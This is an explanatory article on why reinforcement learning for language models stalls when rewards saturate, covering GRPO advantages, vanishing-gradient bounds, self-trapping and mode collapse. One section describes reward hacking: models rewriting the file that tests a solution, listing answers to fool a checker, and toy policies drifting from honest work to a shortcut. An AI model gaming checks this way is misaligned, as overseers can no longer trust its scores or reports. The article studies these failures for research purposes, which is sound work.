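# What happens to learning when reward becomes easy to maximize

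## Reward, learning signal and the meaning of saturation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers first developed the method on board games, video games and control problems. Since the early 2020s, developers of large language models have also used it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text by training on a very large corpus.

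The method depends on some attempts scoring higher than others. If nearly every attempt earns the maximum, the scores give no direction in which to change. This happens more often as models get better. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing tension between what models can do and what their training data can still teach them, as problems that once separated good attempts from bad ones become problems the model always solves. This has several partly independent consequences for the learning signal and the model, and explaining them requires defining some terms first.

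### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses its next action. For a language model, the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, given all the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt, produced by drawing tokens from the policy until the answer is finished. Because the drawing is random, eight rollouts of the same math problem can be eight different solutions, some right and some wrong. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, points out that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes.

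Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice between two words with probabilities of 99% and 1% has about 0.08 bits, and a choice with only one possible outcome has zero. High entropy means that repeated rollouts differ, at least in their wording.

Rewards for language models come from two main sources. For a verifiable reward, a program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs tests on code the model has written, and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Preference tuning relies on judgments of which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. The difference matters for saturation because many rollouts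 can get the maximum score on a pass-or-fail check, while a reward model gives graded scores that rarely tie exactly, even when the outputs are almost equally good.

Both kinds of training often include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The penalty does not depend on the reward, so it keeps pulling the policy back toward the reference model after the reward has stopped changing the policy.

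### From reward to advantage

A reward means little by itself. Verma observes that a score of 0.7 could be very good on a hard question or poor on an easy one. Training therefore needs a baseline, which is the expected score on that task. The advantage is how much better or worse a rollout scores than this baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

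The older way to get a baseline is to train a second network, the critic, that predicts the reward. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, note what this costs with language models: extra memory and computation, and a prediction that is hard to learn when the only feedback is one number at the end of a long attempt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. For rollout *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

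*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts of one math problem, each with reward 1 or 0. If four are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If seven are correct, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33 (dividing by eight rather than seven, as is usual in mathematical treatments). Each correct rollout then gets about +0.38, and the single failure gets about −2.65. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

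| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

With pass-or-fail rewards, the formula simplifies to the one that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) starts from. A correct rollout gets an advantage of √(number wrong / number correct), and a wrong one gets −√(number correct / number wrong). The advantage depends only on these counts and on whether the rollout passed, so on a multiple-choice question a lucky guess earns the same advantage as a sound argument that ends in the same letter. The same holds for a memorized answer or a trick that fools the checker.

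The advantage in the last row of the table is, strictly speaking, zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations and sets it to zero; others add a tiny constant to the denominator, with the same result. A set of rollouts with identical rewards is an uninformative group, also called a silent group, a zero-variance prompt or, in *EchoRL* (2026), advantage degeneration. Eight failures are as uninformative as eight successes because there is no difference in reward to compare. A critic would not help for long, since the advantage is also near zero once the critic has learned to predict a reward of 1.

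If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, and the rollouts are independent, all eight are correct with probability *p*⁸. That is about 0.4% at a success rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.9, and 92% at 0.99. At 0.99, only about one group in thirteen includes an incorrect rollout that the model can learn from. That rollout gets a large negative advantage, but the group's total update is still smaller than the update from an evenly split group.

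Real collections of problems contain many at both ends of the range. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the same reasoning, counting all-wrong groups as well, to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of groups would carry no signal. With 64 rollouts, the share falls to 17%, but this takes eight times as much sampling. These figures describe a fixed model. In a simulated training run with 6,000 very simple policies, the share of groups with no signal climbed toward one as the policies mastered their prompts.

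### What counts as saturated

Reward saturation means that nearly all rollouts earn the highest reward the policy will reach. Researchers apply the term at different scales. Yang and colleagues use it for a group in which every sampled response gets the same maximum reward. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, use it for a problem that the model solves on nearly every rollout. The term can also describe a whole training run whose average reward has come close to its peak, which may be well below a perfect score.

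A model can still make mistakes when reward is saturated in any of these senses. Kim and colleagues sampled 128 solutions from a small reasoning model for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The model never failed on 2,455 questions and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. Both groups look solved to a trainer who samples sixteen rollouts per question, but the model still makes rare errors on the second group that it could learn to avoid.

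A run whose reward stays at zero has no gradient, like a saturated run, but it has stalled because the task is too hard. Verma reports a first attempt in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was beyond the model. It helps to log the shares of all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because all-right groups call for harder problems and all-wrong groups call for easier ones.

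### Four reasons why reward becomes easy

The welcome reason for saturation is that the model has mastered the task. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software functions and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient. If every rollout of a prompt succeeded in one pass through the data, the chance that all would succeed in the next pass was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn tasks through most of training. Mastery should produce this pattern, but so should memorization, because each pass used the same prompts.

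Memorization is the second reason. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for it by replacing correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. A model that earns its reward by reasoning should find a false key harder to match. For a small Llama model on math, the reward curves were nearly identical with up to 90% of the key false. Memorization can also happen before reinforcement learning begins. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5 models scored remarkably well on a popular math test even when they saw only part of each question, which suggests that the problems and their solutions were in the models' pretraining data.

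Third, the model may have found a way to earn the reward without doing what the designers intended, which is called reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a hack if the reward used in training is 1 while the true reward, which the model never sees, is 0. In its environment, a model could solve an arithmetic puzzle or rewrite the file that tests the solution. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a less blatant shortcut. Models were asked for a general rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "it carries a red car". Some simply listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that tested only whether the labels were correct.

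The last reason is that the reward may come from agreement among the model's own answers. Where no answer key exists, trainers sometimes treat the most common answer in a group of rollouts as correct and reward the rollouts that match it. A policy that always gives the same answer then earns full reward whether or not the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, cites a case in which rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. This could also be classed as a shortcut, though an ordinary shortcut exploits a gap in a fixed outside check, and here the standard of correctness changes with the policy.

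Mastery, memorization, shortcuts and empty agreement can all look the same on a plot of reward against training time, with reward climbing and then leveling off near the top. Telling them apart takes a second measurement. Fresh problems separate mastery from memorization, a stricter check exposes shortcuts, and a true answer key exposes empty agreement. In the two reasoning tasks plotted in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training accuracy rose sharply through loopholes while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. More than one of these can also occur in a single run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows a math model through twenty passes over the same problems. The early gains carried over to new problems, but after the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06% while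 accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72%.

A flat reward curve can also hide improvement, which pass@k can help reveal. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem with success rate *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. Averaged over many problems, pass@k at large *k* measures coverage, the range of problems the model can solve at all. A model that always solves half of a test and never solves the rest has the same pass@1 as one that solves every problem half the time, but the second has nearly twice the pass@64. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a run in which the reward showed no upward trend over the last 150 steps, while pass@64 on one class of problems rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The gain is small and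 the reward in that run was very noisy, so the example mainly shows that the reward curve was a poor measure of progress.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Researchers have linked easy reward, or long optimization toward it, to four kinds of damage. One is entropy collapse, in which entropy falls so early or so far that the policy stops trying alternatives while reward could still rise. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, because a model that has found the right answer should put more probability on it.

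Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its outputs on one or a few of many acceptable answers, such as telling the same joke whenever it is asked for one. This can do harm even when the reward can't go any higher, because the user wanted variety, which the reward didn't measure.

Exploration stalls when the policy no longer produces rollouts that would reveal a better strategy. Low entropy is one cause, but exploration can also stall when a policy keeps varying its wording while repeating a single method. Diverse outputs don't guarantee useful learning either. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the Llama model reached its reward ceiling sooner than the Qwen model and kept more diverse outputs afterward, yet it did worse on new problems.

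Finally, loss of plasticity is a decline in the network's ability to learn new things from further training. It may go unnoticed until the task changes. One way to distinguish it from the exploration problem is to imagine training the network on a new task with worked solutions to imitate, so that it doesn't have to discover anything. If it still learns slowly, it has lost plasticity, but if it learns at the normal rate, its plasticity is intact and the problem was in the attempts it was making.

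Several kinds of evidence bear on these effects, and their strength depends on the question. A proof can show that an effect must follow from an update rule, for policies that meet the proof's assumptions. Laboratory experiments are good at identifying causes because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed, but they usually use networks far smaller than those used in practice. Records of large training runs cover the real systems, but many things change at once during those runs. Comparisons of language models before and after preference tuning have a similar weakness, because the two versions often differ in their training data as well as in the kind of training. Trials of remedies can check the other evidence. If putting reward differences back into the data restarts learning, their absence was at least part of the cause. A failed remedy is weaker evidence, since it may have failed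 for unrelated reasons.

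## Mathematical results: how the learning signal fades

An uninformative group is partly due to chance, since a larger group might have included a rollout with a different reward. Most of the relevant proofs assume exact gradients, which remove this chance by averaging the update over every rollout the policy could produce. The learning signal still fades, because this average shrinks as the policy settles on one outcome.

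### A choice among a few actions

Consider a policy that picks one of a few actions. It holds one adjustable number for each action *a*, the logit θ(*a*), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(*a*) = exp θ(*a*) / Σ exp θ(*b*), where the sum runs over all actions *b*.

If one logit rises slightly, the probability of its own action grows at the rate π(*a*)(1 − π(*a*)), and the probability of every other action *b* shrinks at the rate π(*a*)π(*b*). The expected reward is V = Σ π(*b*)*r*(*b*), so its derivative with respect to θ(*a*) is

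π(*a*)*r*(*a*) − π(*a*) Σ π(*b*)*r*(*b*) = π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − V).

The term in brackets is the advantage. Gradient ascent therefore moves each logit at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage.

Either factor, the action's probability or its advantage, can be tiny. The policy tries a rare action so seldom that even an excellent one adds almost nothing to the average update. A very common action has a small advantage because V is close to its reward. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0, and the policy picks the better one with probability *p*. The better action's logit then rises, and the other's falls, at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). This rate is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, 0.0099 at *p* = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at *p* = 0.9999.

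### Bounds that cover language models

A language model computes its logits with a network whose parameters are shared across all prompts, rather than storing a separate logit for every possible answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient shrinks in this setting too. The paper sorts complete answers into success, error and a safe fallback such as "I don't know", with rewards of 1, 0 and something in between. If one of these outcomes has probability *p*, the gradient for that prompt has length at most G(1 − *p*), where G is a constant.

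The proof uses two facts. First, the gradient of an outcome's probability equals that probability times an average direction in parameter space, whose length is limited as long as a small parameter change can't move a logit arbitrarily far. Second, the outcome probabilities add up to one, so any gain for the dominant outcome must come from the others. Arora and colleagues use these facts to write the whole gradient in terms of the rare outcomes, whose total probability is 1 − *p*. The result holds whether the dominant outcome is the best or the worst. But the constant G grows with the maximum answer length, so for long answers the bound is loose until *p* is very close to one.

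Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had earlier proved a bound that doesn't require a dominant outcome. For a prompt whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the gradient is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), and the constant again grows with the output length. A model can spread its probability over thousands of answers and still have almost no gradient if they all earn about the same reward, whether that reward is high or low. The bound therefore applies both to tasks the model has mastered and to tasks it always fails.

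The σ^(2/3) limit applies more broadly, which makes it looser for pass-or-fail rewards. At *p* = 0.99, σ is about 0.1 and σ^(2/3) is about 0.21, while the two-action gradient is only 0.0099. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a tighter limit under its own assumptions: a constant times the reward variance *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks at the same rate as the two-action gradient.

### When the best action changes

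A vanishing gradient does no harm to a policy that has saturated on the best action, because the policy has no more reward to gain. It becomes a problem if the task changes. Suppose action A earns reward 1 and action B earns 0, and training has raised A's probability to *p*. If the rewards are then swapped, B becomes the best action, but its logit rises and A's falls at a rate of only *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1.

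Let *x* be the gap between the two logits. It starts at *x*₀ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and closes at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*). Integrating this until the gap is zero gives the time needed to return to even odds:

T = *x*₀ + sinh *x*₀.

At *p* = 0.99, the gap is 4.6 and the return takes about 54 time units. At *p* = 0.9999, the gap doubles to 9.2, but the return takes about 5,009 units. These figures assume exact gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, one time unit is ten steps.

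The same formula gives the time the original training took to get from even odds to *p*, because the gradient *p*(1 − *p*) was the same on the way up. Each unit of training beyond even odds therefore takes one unit to undo. Moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 takes another 4,955 units and adds less than 0.01 to the average reward. A trainer who lets a solved task run on that long, because it seems harmless, makes the later return to even odds almost a hundred times slower.

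Training on worked answers would be much faster than learning from reward. If the trainer shows the policy that B is correct, B's logit rises at a rate equal to the probability still on A, which is close to one at the start. The policy then returns to even odds in 2.8 units of time if A starts at 0.99, and in 5.1 if A starts at 0.9999. The policy in this example can still change as easily as before, but it learns slowly from reward because it rarely tries B, the action that now earns it.

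Razin and colleagues found the same contrast in small neural networks. They first trained image and text classifiers to spread their predictions over several labels per example, then changed the correct answer for some examples to a single label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach high reward on the altered examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. Poor sampling could not explain the failure, because there were few enough labels to compute exact gradients. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² with reinforcement learning, but only as fast as ln(1/σ) with supervised training.

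### Saturation on a worse action

A policy can also saturate on a worse action even when the task doesn't change. The slow gradient is then harmful from the start, and a second effect can make the problem worse. Mei and Osband (2026) call this second effect self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Their example has three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, respectively.

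The average reward at the start is 0.149, so both good actions have large advantages, 0.851 and 0.751. Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the second-best. The second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast because the policy samples that action five times as often. The second-best action soon takes most of the probability from the worst action.

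At a later point, the policy picks the best action with probability 0.01, the second-best with probability 0.95 and the worst with probability 0.04. The average reward is 0.869. The second-best action earns 0.9, so it still has a positive advantage, but only because the policy sometimes picks the worst action, which lowers the average. Its advantage of 0.031 times its probability of 0.95 gives a rate of 0.029. The best action has a larger advantage, 0.131, but its rate is only 0.0013. The policy's preference for the second-best action is therefore growing more than twenty times as fast as its preference for the best one.

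This continues until the worst action's probability is close to zero. When the policy almost always picks the second-best action, the best action starts to catch up only once its probability is at least four times the worst action's. This threshold is (0.9 − 0.1) / (2 × (1.0 − 0.9)), so it rises as the rewards of the two good actions get closer. By then the best action is also rare, and its probability grows slowly.

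The example comes from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the policy took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. With the two small starting probabilities swapped, so that the best action began at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. The average reward at the start differed by only 0.004 between the two runs.

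### A guarantee with a hidden constant

Mei and colleagues also proved that the policy's reward always approaches the best possible reward, given exact gradients and a logit for every action in every state. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of iterations *t*, or O(1/*t*), and they showed that the plain method can't beat this rate. For a single choice, the constant is 1/*c*², where *c* is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training, so the constant is a million if that probability drops to 0.001.

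Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* how bad the constant can get when a task consists of many linked decisions. They built a chain of states with at most three actions in each. Even though training starts with equal probabilities for all actions, covers every state and uses exact gradients, the number of iterations needed to come within a modest distance of the best policy grows at least exponentially with how far into the future rewards matter.

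Learning is slow because reward is delayed. The right action in one state leads to more reward only after the policy has learned what to do in another, and until then the probability of choosing the right action shrinks. In the main states of the chain, learning time grows at least as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, 1,000 iterations would become about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

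The two results are compatible because the O(1/*t*) guarantee puts no useful limit on its constant. Li and colleagues designed their chain to be hard, so their theorem shows that exponential time is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The theorem also applies only to plain softmax policy gradient. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the way softmax compresses small probabilities, has a known bound on the number of iterations it needs, and that bound doesn't grow with the number of states.

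### What changes with a different update

The reward swap is simple enough to compare several update rules exactly. The table shows how long each takes to return to even odds. The GRPO columns use its average update, and the gated rule is the limiting form of the method Mei and Osband propose.

| Probability of the old action | Plain policy gradient | Gated rule | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups | Training on correct answers |
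|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 54 | 58 | 22 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 511 | 193 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 0.9999 | 5,009 | 5,015 | 1,896 | 100 | 5.1 |

The rules take steps of different sizes, so changing the learning rate would raise or lower all the values in a column. It is therefore better to compare how fast the values grow down each column.

**A learned value function.** Replacing the true average reward with a critic's prediction doesn't change the first column. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard proof that a baseline contributes zero on average if it doesn't depend on the action, because the probabilities always sum to one. But the critic does change which rollouts carry the signal. Just after a swap at 0.99, an accurate critic would predict a reward of 0.01. The 99% of rollouts that fail would then move the logits by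 only 0.0001 each, and nearly all the learning would come from the 1% that succeed. With an outdated critic that still predicts 1, each failure moves the logits by 0.01 and successes don't move them at all. The average is 0.0099 either way, but the signal is steadier with the outdated critic because it is spread over the 99% of rollouts that fail. GRPO has no memory of past rewards, so it lacks this source of signal.

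This advantage fades as the critic catches up, and with more than two actions a failure doesn't reveal which alternative is better. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) makes fuller use of the outdated critic. Its update changes only the logit of the action the policy took. The update matches the usual gradient on average if the critic is right, but if the critic is too optimistic, it pushes the policy back toward trying every action. A critic that is too pessimistic has the opposite effect and can lock in a bad action early. The paper tests the update on two simulated control tasks by swapping the left and right actions halfway through training. On one task, getting a car up a hill, the standard update failed to recover with the settings that had worked best before the swap. The new update recovered, and the policy's entropy jumped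 at the swap. The difference was smaller on the other task.

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation offsets part of the shrinkage. Bay and Yearick show that with very large groups, the gradient for a prompt becomes √(*p*(1 − *p*)) instead of *p*(1 − *p*). In the table, cutting the new best action's probability by a factor of a hundred then makes the return take ten times as long, instead of nearly a hundred times. For a single prompt, the division changes the speed of learning but not its goal. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still maximizes a function that increases with the probability of a correct answer.

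Groups of eight lose most of this benefit. At 0.9999, only about one group in 1,250 includes the newly correct action, and the division can't help in the others. In that range the average update is about 2.6 times the plain one, so the column grows almost as steeply as the first. Uninformative groups can be common in practice. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a run in which 69% of 800 groups were uninformative, and most of those contained only failures.

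The division also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, if the signal contains any noise, the squared error of the update grows at least in inverse proportion to the reward variance. At a success rate of 0.99, that is about a hundredfold. Larger advantages don't in themselves improve learning. Yang and colleagues added imaginary failures to groups in which every rollout had succeeded. This made the advantages nonzero, and adding more failures made them larger, but it didn't distinguish one success from another. The average score over eight tests was 36.6 with one imaginary failure and 32.4 with eight.

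**A logarithmic objective.** Arora and colleagues keep the gradient from shrinking by maximizing the logarithm of the success probability, plus a similar term for avoiding errors. Taking the logarithm cancels the small probability that multiplies the gradient. They prove that the gradient then stays away from zero near a bad outcome, provided the network can still shift probability toward a better one. In the two-action example, the exact update is the same as training on correct answers, so the last column applies. The proof covers only exact gradients. In their sampled version, the success term is zero whenever no rollout in the group succeeds, so the rarity of successes still limits learning.

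### Delightful Policy Gradient

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) weights each action's contribution to the update using its advantage and its surprisal, −ln π(*a*), which is large for rare actions. Osband calls the product of the two delight and passes it through a function that gives a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is near 1 for rare actions that turn out well, near 0 for rare actions that turn out badly, and about one half for common actions. Osband's reasoning is that the policy already avoids rare bad actions, so making them even less likely achieves little.

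This weakens self-trapping, because rare bad actions give the second-best action its positive advantage. Mei and Osband analyze a limiting form of the rule, which drops every action with a negative advantage. In their example, at probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04, the best action's logit grows about four times as fast as the second-best's under this form. Under the plain gradient, it grows more than twenty times slower than the second-best's. With the ordinary, softer weights, the second-best action's logit still grows about three times as fast as the best's at those probabilities. The proof for the softer rule applies only closer to full commitment, and only if the best action holds a fair share of the remaining probability.

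Mei and Osband describe the escape time as logarithmic in how strongly the starting policy favors the wrong action over the best one. Their bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the wrong action's starting probability, so a deeply saturated policy can still take very long to escape, as the reward swap shows. The gated rule removes the false encouragement that a mediocre action gets from worse ones, but it doesn't make the policy try a forgotten action more often. The reward swap has only two actions, so no third action encourages the wrong one, and the gated rule is slightly slower than the plain gradient.

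The rule also has a weakness that the plain gradient lacks. Mei and Osband construct a task with two equally likely situations and one parameter that sets the probability of a risky action in both. The risky action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, while the alternative always earns 0. The best policy never takes the risk, and the plain gradient learns it. The limiting gated rule discards the direct penalty from the −100 because its advantage is negative, and settles on taking the risk one time in eleven, for an average loss of about 4 per attempt. With the softer weights, the probability of taking the risk settles at about 0.116. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the update as deliberately biased and notes that the scale and baseline of the advantage matter more than usual.

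### From tables to large networks

The self-trapping analysis and the convergence rates apply to tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every action in every situation, so learning in one situation doesn't change the logits in another. A language model shares parameters across problems. Practice on one problem can therefore raise the probability of a good method on another where the model has never sampled it, and the model can escape the trap far more quickly than the tabular analysis suggests. Shared parameters can also be harmful, as the risky-action example shows. The tabular proofs establish that a mechanism exists, but not how strong it is in a network.

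Mei and Osband tested their rule in a small network that classified handwritten digits and learned only whether each guess was right. They first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for up to 10,000 steps, and then switched to reinforcement learning. The plain gradient did worse the longer the bad training had lasted, while the gated rule reached about the same error each time. This is good evidence that the rule helps a network recover, but weaker evidence for the self-trapping explanation, because every wrong digit earned zero, so no action was worse than the one the network was stuck on. Osband's own analysis suggests another cause, which is that the plain gradient gives little weight to images the network usually gets wrong, and gating shifts some of the weight back to them.

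The bounds by Arora and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues cover large networks, but they limit the size of an exact gradient for one prompt, not how long learning takes. Modern training uses optimizers such as Adam, which rescale updates according to the size of recent gradients. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a saturated prompt still contributes almost nothing next to prompts with varied rewards. Their experiments used Adam and still showed the slowdown. If nearly every prompt in a batch is saturated, rescaling could restore the size of the update, but a few unusual rollouts would then determine its direction.

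Theory and practice also differ on a common remedy, a bonus for entropy. Mei and colleagues proved that the bonus keeps every action's probability above a floor, which speeds up convergence from O(1/*t*) to an exponential rate, though toward a slightly different policy. But Garg and colleagues saw no apparent improvement when they added one to the standard update in the control tasks with swapped actions, and Razin and colleagues saw none in language models. A language model can produce so many different texts that a little extra randomness mostly yields more answers with the same low reward, whereas it soon finds the right action when there are only a few to try.

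## Mathematical results: why maximizing reward narrows outputs

A policy that earns full reward may give many different answers or nearly always the same one. Suppose a coding task has a hundred correct solutions and an automatic check gives each a reward of 1. A policy that always writes the same correct solution has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that writes all hundred equally often. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies reach the maximum in such cases, and that expected reward doesn't favor any of them. Training still usually changes the mix of correct answers, because the update rule favors answers that are already common.

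### How an early lead grows

Under the plain policy gradient, each answer's logit rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. If answers 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, they have the same advantage *A*, so the logit of the more common one, say answer 1, rises faster. The log of their odds, ln(π(1)/π(2)), grows at the rate *A* × (π(1) − π(2)). The rate is positive as long as the policy sometimes gives a worse answer, because that keeps the average reward below what answers 1 and 2 earn. The alignment research group Geodesic proves that the odds then keep growing throughout training under exact gradient flow.

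Suppose, for example, that a policy gives correct answer 1 with probability 0.06, correct answer 2 with probability 0.04, and a wrong answer otherwise. During training, exp(−θ(2)) − exp(−θ(1)) and the sum of the three logits both stay constant, and together they determine the whole path of the logits.

| Share of wrong answers | Odds of answer 1 to answer 2 | Time units since the start |
|---|---|---|
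| 90% | 1.5 to 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.2 to 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 4.4 to 1 | 17 |
| 1% | 12 to 1 | 69 |
| 0.01% | 113 to 1 | 5,100 |

The two correct answers always earn the same reward, yet by the time the policy is 99% correct, it gives one of them twelve times as often as the other. After that, the policy concentrates further only slowly, because both answers have an advantage equal to the share of wrong answers, which is shrinking.

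In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same kind of equation for any pair of outcomes and conclude that collapse onto a few of them is inevitable. For equally good answers, the odds grow more slowly than the exponential rate they describe, because the advantage fades. In the example, the odds eventually grow only with the square root of time. Answer 1 still takes all the probability in the limit, which is consistent with their conclusion.

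With exact gradients, two equally rewarded answers that started with the same probability would stay equally probable, but random sampling can make one more probable than the other. Geodesic simulated many runs from a starting point where two equally rewarded actions had the same probability and a third action earned less. Whichever good action came up more often in the first few groups got larger updates, which made it more likely to come up again. The final policies varied even between runs with identical settings, and they varied more with small groups and a high learning rate.

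The same dynamics apply to anything the reward ignores. Geodesic also models a system with two motives that produce the same behavior in training, one of which leads to failure in new situations. The motive with the larger initial share comes to dominate, and the training curves don't show which one did. In another model, honest work earns 0.8 on average and a shortcut earns 1. If the shortcut is rare enough at first, the policy learns honest work and switches to the shortcut only after enough further training, much like the slow escape from the second-best action in Mei and Osband's example. Under exact gradients, an early lead permanently decides the outcome only when the rewards are tied. These models have three options and one task, and Geodesic presents them as aids to intuition rather than as evidence about language models.

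Sinha and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the suspected cause, the factor of probability in the update, which they cancelled by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the modified version found all four. The gain on a four-dimensional grid was much smaller.

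This change also creates a training signal in some cases where GRPO has none. If all eight rollouts are correct, but six give one answer and two give another, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4, and the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73. The method needs a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same outcome. Long solutions almost never match word for word, so counting exact matches would usually treat every rollout as unique and change nothing.

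### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie between equally rewarded policies. With a penalty of strength β, the policy π should maximize

Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)),

where the sums run over all possible answers *y* and π_ref is the reference model. Each answer in effect earns its reward minus a charge, β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), which grows as the policy uses that answer more than the reference model does. At the optimum, the reward minus the charge must be equal for all answers. Otherwise the policy could gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. Solving for π gives

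π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof that this optimum is unique. For any policy π, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, and that divergence is zero only when the two are the same. Maximizing reward under this penalty is therefore the same as matching a fixed target distribution.

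The constant Z cancels when one compares two answers:

π\*(1)/π\*(2) = (π_ref(1)/π_ref(2)) × exp((*r*(1) − *r*(2))/β).

Suppose two answers are equally common in the reference model and receive rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 1 and the odds favor the first answer by about 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.01, the exponent is 10 and the odds are about 22,000 to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, the exponent is 100 and the odds are about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. If the rewards are equal, the exponent is zero and the odds are the same as in the reference model for any β.

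The paper's title comes from this formula. When rewards differ slightly and β is small, the policy that maximizes the training objective puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring answer. Better exploration, more data or a perfect optimizer would only bring the model closer to that policy.

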